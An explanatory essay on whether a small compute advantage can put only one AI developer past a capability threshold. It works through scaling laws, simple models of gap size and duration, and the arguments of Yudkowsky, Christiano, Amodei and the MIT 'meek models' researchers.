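# When a small compute advantage puts only one side past an AI capability threshold

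## Compute, capability and what counts as a threshold

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until the network predicts text well. A second stage of training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and developers who use more of it have generally built stronger models. On average the improvement is gradual, but individual abilities can improve abruptly. A model may fail at a task nearly every time, while a successor trained with only somewhat more arithmetic may succeed nearly every time. A developer or country with slightly more computing power than its rival might therefore have, for a while, an ability that the rival lacks altogether. How likely this is and how long it could last depend on how ability grows with computing power and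 on what counts as having an ability.

### Training compute and loss

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the network's adjustable numbers) per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. Training real models takes compute of that order. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

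The compute margin, r, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Margins from roughly 1.2 to 3 count as small. For example, if the leader has 9 × 10^25 operations and the follower has 6 × 10^25, r is 1.5.

Pretraining loss is the most direct measure of what compute achieves. It tracks how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

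Loss falls with compute along a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts loss by the same percentage. The best-known plots of this come from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, and the podcast CoRecursive reproduces them with similar curves for the amount of data and the number of parameters. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, 1.5 times the compute would lower loss by 2% and ten times would lower it by 11%.

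The power law is an empirical regularity, but part of its smoothness comes from averaging the loss over all tokens. Suppose a model suddenly learns a kind of arithmetic that accounts for one token in ten thousand, and the probability it gives the correct token in those cases rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens drops by about 2.2, but its overall loss drops by only 0.0002, too little to notice on the curve. A smooth loss curve therefore can't tell us whether there were abrupt changes underneath it.

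In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers. The post included the company's own measurements on a fixed set of its code. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The step from GPT-4 to the mathematics model raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token from 40% to 47%. Those two numbers would not lead anyone to expect new theorems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making the point that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

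Loss also leaves out the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose by about 7 points a year, roughly half the pace of the best such models.

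### Scores that combine many tests

Those capability scores come from, or resemble, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a score between 0 and 100%. Any one benchmark is informative only for a short time, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by giving each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score is then

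expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores at once. Overlaps do the work: two models that never sat the same test are still comparable if other models sat both of their tests.

Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate. Over the same period developers multiplied their compute and improved their algorithms. When people say that capability grows with log compute, they mean that the score is linear in the logarithm of its inputs, so it gains a constant amount whenever they multiply by a constant factor. The fitting procedure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses no dates or compute figures, so it does not build in the trend.

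The straight line has nevertheless changed slope once. Models that do not reason at length before answering gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of progress and found that two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, worked best on three of them. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore gets the most feedback.

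A composite score is likely to look smooth because it covers thousands of problems of very different difficulty, and each increase in compute lets models solve a few more of them. The total rises steadily whether models become able to solve each problem suddenly or gradually. The steadiness of the ECI is therefore weak evidence about how abruptly any particular ability arrives.

In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, as getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which put many harder coding problems within reach. Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025. Willison was giving an impression, and the change he noticed may have been partly due to better tools around the models, but if there was a capability line, it did not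 show up in the ECI scores.

### Why a threshold needs a task and a success rate

Capability has no natural unit, so defining a threshold as a "big" jump in capability leaves "big" without a fixed meaning. Epoch AI set the ECI scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and describes the scale as linear only in theory, in the sense that a ten-point gain ought to be equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The same two models might therefore be five points apart on one scale and a factor of two apart on the other, and neither figure is a truer measure of the gap. The intervals on the ECI also depend on the choice of the logistic curve. A different S-curve would stretch some and shrink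 others while leaving the ranking of models almost unchanged.

Stretching a capability scale doesn't change whether a model can do a particular task. A "qualitative gap" between two developers therefore has to mean that one side's model does a stated task reliably and the other's does not. The claim should also state the success rate required, since this depends on the use. Someone searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can check may accept one success in a hundred attempts because failures do little harm, but someone who lets a model move money unattended needs a success rate far above 99%. Two analysts can disagree about whether a threshold lies between the same two models simply because they have different uses in mind.

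Thresholds also fall at different levels of overall capability for different tasks. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. A version of GPT-5 nano three points lower on the index scored 8% on FrontierMath, less than half GPT-5 mini's score. Three points is equivalent to less than three months of recent frontier progress.

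### Three simple models

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by using better algorithms and data, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this reduction software progress. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data, so it accounts for both kinds of improvement. A capability threshold, C*, is the level of effective compute around which success on a stated task goes from rare to reliable.

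**When only the leader is across.** Write C_F for the follower's effective compute and C_L for the leader's. Only the leader is past the threshold when

C_F < C* ≤ C_L.

If the two sides are equally efficient, C_L is r times C_F, and the condition holds whenever the follower is below the threshold by a factor of r or less. This requires no minimum advantage, so in this model every threshold has a period when only the leader is past it, even at r = 1.01. The interesting quantities are how long that period lasts and how much the two sides differ during it.

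**How large the gap can be.** Suppose that success on the task follows a logistic S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Let the transition width, W, be the factor of effective compute that takes success from 10% to 90%. In terms of odds (successes per failure) that is a move from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. On a logistic curve the odds grow as a power of effective compute, so the exponent k has to satisfy W^k = 81. The two sides differ most when they sit symmetrically around the 50% point, the leader a factor of √r above it and the follower the same factor below. Working out the two success rates and subtracting gives

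largest gap = tanh(ln 3 × ln r / ln W),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

For r = 1.5 and W = 3, the leader succeeds 69% of the time and the follower 31%, a gap of 38 percentage points. With W = 100, they succeed 55% and 45% of the time, a gap of about 10 points. The margin r must be at least as large as the width W to put the leader at 90% and the follower at 10%, which is close to what people mean by "can" and "cannot". A 1.5-fold compute advantage is large enough only for tasks on which a 1.5-fold increase in compute takes any developer from rare to reliable success.

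The choice of success rate can conceal this. Suppose a buyer requires 80% and the leader has just reached it. The follower is at 73% if W = 100 and at 44% if W = 3. In the first case, "only one side is past the threshold" is true but not very alarming.

**How long it lasts.** If both sides' effective compute grows g-fold a year, the follower needs to grow by a factor of r to stand where the leader stood. The one-sided window is therefore

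ln r / ln g years.

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, then g = 24 and a 1.5-fold margin lasts about a month and a half. The sixfold figure is an estimate by Ho and colleagues. It is uncertain, but the duration is not very sensitive to it. Threefold growth in efficiency would give two months, and tenfold about 1.3.

| Compute margin r | Largest gap, W = 3 | Largest gap, W = 10 | Largest gap, W = 100 | Window at g = 24 |
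|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18 points | 9 points | 4 points | 3 weeks |
| 1.5 | 38 points | 19 points | 10 points | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 80 points | 48 points | 26 points | 4 months |
| 10 | 98 points | 80 points | 50 points | nearly 9 months |

The second and third formulas are connected. At g = 24, going from 10% to 90% success takes about four months for a task with W = 3 and nearly a year and a half for one with W = 100. The size of the gap depends only on how the follower's delay compares with this transition time, so a six-week delay matters a lot for the first task and very little for the second.

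At the recent trend, a month and a half of progress adds just under two ECI points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single frontier model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A 1.5-fold advantage could therefore be smaller than the measurement error of the best composite score available and still, if W were small enough, determine which side had a given ability. FrontierMath gives a very crude estimate of W. If the two scores above lay on one S-curve, the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 14 ECI points, or a year of progress, which makes W about 24 and the largest gap at r = 1.5 about 14 percentage points. Two scores are too few to fit a curve reliably, though, and a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems has a wider transition than any single problem in it.

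All of this rests on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that both sides are equally efficient. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a follower whose algorithms are just under three months ahead of the leader's can cancel a 1.5-fold deficit in compute. Efficiency may also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in a run of 10^25. If that benefit grew steadily in between, a 1.5-fold margin in compute would become a margin of about 1.57 in effective compute, so the correction is minor when the margin is small.

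The second assumption is that both developers follow the same path, so equal effective compute means equal success on the task. GPT-4o and o3 show that two models with the same pretraining loss can perform very differently. A follower that puts more of its effort into reinforcement learning on the task may cross the threshold first.

The third assumption is steady growth, and recent data cast doubt on it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The ECI shows no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och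 kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Windows shrink if growth speeds up for everyone, but if it speeds up only for the leading side, r itself grows and the third formula no longer applies.

That last possibility matters most for thresholds that feed back into AI research, where crossing might raise the leader's g before the follower crosses. The formulas don't determine whether it would, or how large W is for the abilities people worry about. The size of W matters because a 1.5-fold margin opens a wide gap at W = 3 but a slight one at W = 100. If efficiency differs between rivals by more than their compute does, the developer with more compute may not be the leader.

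## The view that a small compute edge can decide who has a capability

Nobody has measured the transition width, W, for the abilities that people worry about, so those who expect narrow transitions draw their arguments from brains, nuclear physics and the history of science. Most of them are writing about how suddenly AI as a whole might advance. Applying their arguments to rivals requires inferring that an ability that appears abruptly as compute grows over time should also separate two developers with different amounts of compute at the same time.

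### The argument from brains

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the best-known version of the argument:

1. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, with no special module for engineering.
2. The brains of human ancestors grew slightly bigger and slightly better, one step at a time.
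3. Humans have reached the moon, and chimpanzees can't.

Making a thinking system a few times larger, with modest upgrades, can therefore give it abilities that the smaller system lacks altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if this happened with humans, "it can probably happen with AIs too".

Neuroscience gives the first premise considerable support. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with 28 billion in chimpanzees, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has roughly twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, but *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that it has the same layers and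 the same mix of cell types.

But evolution changed more than size. Elephants have about 251 billion neurons, only 5.6 billion of them in the cortex, so a large total is not enough. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's figures that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Human Intelligence Secrets Revealed by Chimp Brains* describes a burst of growth in the connections between brain cells that happens in human infants but not in chimpanzees. UTMB, a medical school in Texas, points to research that found uniquely human connections in regions linked to language. People with a rare developmental disorder that leaves them with chimpanzee-sized brains still use language far better than chimpanzees do.

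Yudkowsky (2013) agrees that brain size was not the main cause, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he called the differences between humans and chimpanzees "almost certainly algorithmic". Organs can change size quickly when natural selection favours it, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He still thinks size mattered. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had merely let hominids do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk to save energy. Their brains grew instead, so the better algorithms must have made additional neurons more valuable. Similarly, extra compute may be worth more to an AI developer with better algorithms, though we can't estimate how much more from the fossil record.

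The difference between the two brains is also much larger than 1.5-fold, since tripling a quantity takes nearly three successive 1.5-fold increases. Brain size corresponds more naturally to a model's parameter count than to its training compute. If a developer increases parameters and training text in the same proportion, a model three times as large needs nine times the compute, and 1.5 times the compute allows a model only 22% larger. Yudkowsky rules out that a 25% larger brain automatically yields superintelligence, since human brains already vary by that much.

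If we generously assume that size explained everything and that the whole transition from chimpanzee to human abilities fell within that ninefold range of compute, W would be at most 9, and the largest gap at r = 1.5 would be at least 20 percentage points. The gap could be far larger if the transition took up only a small part of the range, which nobody can check because the intermediate species are extinct.

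Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made an influential objection, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argues that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that could do science or accumulate culture, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Such changes then arose more or less by accident, and abilities that had never been selected for improved sharply. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should find such improvements early and in small steps. Quintin Pope likewise argues, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that the human leap happened for "evolution-specific reasons".

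*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also contains the most careful replies. Developers can overlook simple ideas for a long time, as the field did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose only a network's general design and leave the details to an automatic training process, so they may miss what would make it much more capable. The value of culture may also rise abruptly, whatever natural selection favours. For example, if animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through ten copies on average before one gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through twenty. The essay gives only about a 30% probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

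AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises another objection: if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, so no cheap jump would remain. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole industry will leap ahead by buying more chips. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a gap will open between rivals, because one of them may be unable to buy more.

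Yudkowsky and Soares note that a threefold increase doesn't take AI developers long. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, had about 1.8 trillion, roughly a thousandfold increase in four years. At that pace, models triple in size in under eight months. Growth this fast makes it more likely that somebody will cross a given threshold soon, but it also means a follower on the same path won't be far behind.

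### The argument from chain reactions

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies out, and one neutron leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself, which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction sustains itself and grows.

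Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team crossed this line in Chicago in December 1942. They pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

The argument is that AI development may include a process that dies out when some quantity is below a critical value and sustains itself when the quantity is above it. The most obvious candidate is AI systems doing the research that improves AI. If the quantity rises smoothly with compute, a little more compute could make the process self-sustaining. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of progress produces k further units, and that k is proportional to compute. A follower with k = 0.8 gets five units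 of progress in total from each unit it puts in. A leader with 1.5 times the compute has k = 1.2, so its progress keeps compounding.

A small margin could matter most through this mechanism, but the effect depends heavily on how k responds to compute. If k rose only with the tenth root of compute, a 1.5-fold margin would raise it by 4%, and the leader would be past the critical point without the follower only while the follower's k was between 0.96 and 1.

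The leader's advantage also depends on how fast the process grows past the critical point. Fermi's reaction grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium's fission products release after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediately released neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the simple model with 24-fold annual growth, a 1.5-fold margin puts the follower between six and seven weeks behind. If the process past the critical point doubled output once a year, the leader's output would be 9% higher than the follower's when the follower crossed that point. If it doubled output every week, the leader's output would be about a hundred times the follower's.

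This view needs evidence that AI has a critical point, and nobody has calculated one for AI as Fermi did for uranium when he worked out that his pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky writes that he is not arguing by analogy. He thinks that adding hardware alone might push an AI past k = 1, the critical point, but he sees little way to estimate the probability, and his example is a group that runs a promising system on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He also denies that there is a fixed amount of compute to watch for, because better algorithms keep changing how much the same hardware can do. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also says that nobody knows where AI's thresholds lie.

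AI Impacts objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Yudkowsky answers that people have never been able to use the gains from their inventions to enlarge their brains or redesign their own thinking, while an AI could do both. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish how large k is.

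Yudkowsky also describes a case in which a seven-day lead grows into a wide technological gap. The leading project keeps its discoveries to itself, there are few competitors, and rivals' systems are too different to exchange improvements. He points out that hominids pulled away from chimpanzees because their useful mutations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, while poorer countries can catch up with richer ones by importing knowledge. In this scenario, an unshared improvement in algorithms puts the leader past k = 1. The scenario shows how a small lead could grow, but the lead need not come from compute.

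### The argument from exceptional ability

The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small differences in intelligence near the top of the human range must make a large difference to what someone can achieve. Its example is Albert Einstein, who in 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, proposed that light comes in quanta, explained why tiny particles jitter in a fluid, and published special relativity. According to the post, Einstein achieved far more than other leading physicists even though he was only somewhat better at reasoning and at seeing deep connections, and his brain had much the same design and training as theirs.

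The post compares a person 6.4 standard deviations above the average with one at 5.4. If ability follows a normal curve, the first is about one person in 13 billion and the second one in 30 million, yet the gap between them is the same as between an average person and someone who just makes the top sixth.

The Einstein example is hard to use for predicting the effect of a compute margin, because Einstein had no such margin. According to the post, his brain did not need three times the training of an ordinary physics professor's. Also according to the post, forecasts based on compute will probably work poorly, and doubling the training compute of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, might not turn a great physics professor into an Einstein. Brain size is not much help either. It correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, so it would account for only 9% of the variation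 even if Yudkowsky were wrong to suspect confounding factors such as childhood nutrition. If anything, the Einstein example suggests that a rival with less compute but a better design could come out ahead.

It is also hard to infer ability from discoveries, because the credit goes to whoever is first. One commenter on the post suggested that a slightly better physicist might get credit for most of a period's discoveries even if several others were about to make them. Einstein's theory of light quanta counts against this explanation. Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed its predictions about the photoelectric effect, but he still rejected the theory. Most physicists seem to have doubted it until 1923, eighteen years after Einstein proposed it, so they were hardly close to finding it themselves.

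Another commenter on the post argued that evolution never tuned most people for abstract physics, so a few lucky variations could bring large gains, whereas developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning. The authors find a version of this plausible, but reply that other outstanding scientists presumably had similar luck, and that it is surprising how far Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann outdid them.

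### The argument for export controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argues that access to chips may decide whether one country or two will have the most powerful AI. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips, but if export controls kept China from getting them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least temporarily. Amodei called this a unipolar world and thought the lead might last because AI can help build better AI.

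The margin in this argument is large. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. If it still had 50,000 when an American rival reached one million, r would be 20. The largest gap would then be 61 percentage points even for an ability with W = 100, and the one-sided window would last about 11 months at 24-fold annual growth. Amodei's argument therefore doesn't need sudden thresholds, and he describes scaling as smooth. In his made-up illustration, each tenfold increase in spending lets a model solve another 20% of important coding tasks. At that rate, a 20-fold margin adds 26 percentage points and a 1.5-fold margin adds 3.5. In an interview with ChinaTalk the following month, he again said that DeepSeek's place near the frontier would depend on getting chips "at a much larger scale".

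The essay does contain one example of a small margin. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, to be close to American models seven to ten months older. He also guessed that algorithmic progress cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a follower with half to a third as much compute would need six to nine and a half months to catch up through efficiency alone, which is close to the delay he reported. The agreement may be a coincidence, since he compared companies' total chips, not the compute used in particular training runs. Still, by his account, a gap of this size delayed DeepSeek by months but did not prevent it from reaching a similar capability.

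He did see a sharper difference in practical programming, where he thought there was "just no comparison" between DeepSeek's model and Claude. But he gave this as an example of how models have different strengths that a scaling curve does not show, so it is not evidence that a small compute margin caused the difference.

### What has to be true for a small edge to decide

For a 1.5-fold margin to leave one side able and the other unable, at least one of three things has to be true of AI itself:

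- Some important abilities have a transition width of about 1.5 or less. Jason Wei, Deep Ganguli and their colleagues reported abrupt jumps in test scores in 2022, but the jumps must be in what models can do and not just in how researchers score them.
- Gradual improvements multiply over the many steps of a long task, so that a slightly more reliable model finishes work that its rival almost never finishes.
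- AI research has a critical point, and progress beyond it is fast enough to open a wide gap before a follower a month or two behind gets there too.

Even then, the side with more compute could lose its advantage to a rival with better algorithms, and it must keep its models and discoveries from that rival long enough to use them.

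## The view that small compute edges stay small

The opposing argument is that each further increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, while better chips and algorithms keep making the leader's past achievements cheaper to copy. A rival with slightly less compute should therefore never be far behind.

### Diminishing returns to compute

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the boldest version of this argument. It compares a developer of "meek" models, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that budget by 3.57 each year. It concludes that the second developer eventually has almost no advantage, even though the ratio of the two budgets grows without limit.

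They use a loss law fitted to earlier training runs:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is effective compute. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible, and it starts at 0.85 for both developers, since $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the big spender's grows 14-fold.

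At those rates, the fixed-budget developer removes 19% of its remaining reducible loss each year and the big spender removes 34%. The gap widens at first because the big spender improves faster. Later the big spender has little reducible loss left, while the other developer keeps improving, so the gap narrows.

| Years since equal budgets | Ratio of budgets | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
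| 3.3 (the peak) | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The last row is hypothetical, since the run would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year. The timing also depends on the exponent. With the smaller one from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling study, the peak comes after about ten years.

If the leader always has 1.5 times the follower's compute, the gap in loss is always 6% of the follower's reducible loss, so it shrinks from the start as that loss falls. With 9 × 10^25 operations against 6 × 10^25, the loss law gives a gap of 0.007. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% reliability, which of two models predicts it better. The answer is about 13 tokens at a gap of 0.20 and about 400 at 0.007.

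Real data fit the model less well. The gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens narrowed quickly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. But this compares the cost of running models, and a company with a huge training budget may have built the cheap one. To compare training budgets, the researchers had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute. On that measure the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, likewise describes the data as suggestive but sparse.

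More recent figures don't show convergence either. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models whose parameters anyone can download trailed the best closed models by three months. The lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but four months is still short.

The argument assumes that both developers train models to predict the next token in the same fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let models learn things that human text does not contain, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models trained in these ways.

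The "meek models" argument also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, which later work by some of the same researchers calls into question. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and extrapolated the results. They estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for training runs as large as those of 2023, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for runs of 10^16 operations. Most of the difference comes from the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. A developer limited to small training runs would therefore miss some of the progress that the argument assumes everyone gets.

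The correction is smaller when the two sides have nearly equal compute. In the extrapolation, the advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% for each 4.1-fold increase in compute, so a 1.5-fold compute advantage would act like one of about 1.7-fold. Even that may be too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that developers short of compute might find algorithms suited to small runs.

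### A narrow gap can still contain a threshold

One objection to this view is that two models with nearly the same loss can be on opposite sides of a threshold. Gundlach and colleagues concede this and give elementary mathematics as an example.

The follower's delay in reaching the leader's level can also grow or stay constant while the loss gap shrinks. In their model, the fixed-budget developer needs 1.93 years to make the progress that the big spender makes in one. It reaches the big spender's third-year level after 5.8 years and the tenth-year level after more than 19, so the delay grows from under three years to over nine, although the loss gap shrinks for most of that period. With a constant 1.5-fold margin and constant growth, the delay stays the same however small the difference in loss becomes.

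In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the MIT group (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that two developers always converge on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of one-hour tasks that a model completes. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm rises by only 7% when compute increases from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. The same two models can therefore converge on one measure while one of them stays ahead on the other.

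Developers eventually converge on abilities that have a fixed threshold. If most of the harm comes once a model can, say, guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, developers with fixed budgets will eventually cross that threshold too. Fogelson and colleagues therefore describe compute controls on such abilities as a delay rather than a permanent limit. They don't deny that the leader may have the ability alone for a while, and they note that the gap may widen before it closes.

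Their illustration can also be used to estimate the effect of a small margin. They assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, that a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, and that frontier effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. Under these assumptions, a 1.5-fold compute margin makes the leader's time horizon 22% longer and raises its success rate on tasks of any given length by at most 4 percentage points. The corresponding transition width is about 35,000, far above any in the earlier table. This estimate is probably the best numerical support for the view that small edges stay small, but it averages over many tasks of the same length, and a single task could have a much narrower transition.

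### The slightly worse system that comes first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" makes a more general case for gradual change. It revived some of the economist Robin Hanson's arguments and added new ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects that before any incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one with effects almost as large.

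Christiano's reason is partly commercial. He argues that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

Christiano compares earlier and later systems, but the argument also applies to rivals. A follower on the same path with two thirds of the leader's compute has roughly the system the leader had six or seven weeks ago. If that system was nearly as useful as the leader's current one, so is the follower's. The gap in Christiano's example is much larger than a factor of 1.5. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, an AI trained six months earlier for half the money has only about a fifth of the effective compute.

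Yudkowsky responds to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that there is usually a precursor but denies that it has nearly the same effects. Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thinks the commercial argument works only for someone who has already ruled out thresholds.

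He is right about the logic. The prospect of profit gives developers a reason to look for a valuable system at half the price, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The two also disagree about general intelligence. Christiano expects developers to pursue generality early, even if it makes systems more expensive or slower, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doubts that such a system would stay weak for years once its developer gave it 100 times as much compute. A hundredfold increase is far larger than a 1.5-fold margin, so on this point the two could both be right about small edges.

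### Jumps in the history of technology

If jumps are common in technology generally, Christiano's expectation is a poor default. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for jumps in 37 technological trends. The researchers measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts (2019) calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred.

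AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten events that caused large jumps clearly out of line with the earlier trend, and five that caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too uncertain for the departures to mean much. The investigation covered thousands of years of history and notes that its researchers mostly picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps. Clear, large jumps are therefore probably rarer in technology as a whole than the counts suggest, but they do happen, and some of the mechanisms look relevant to AI.

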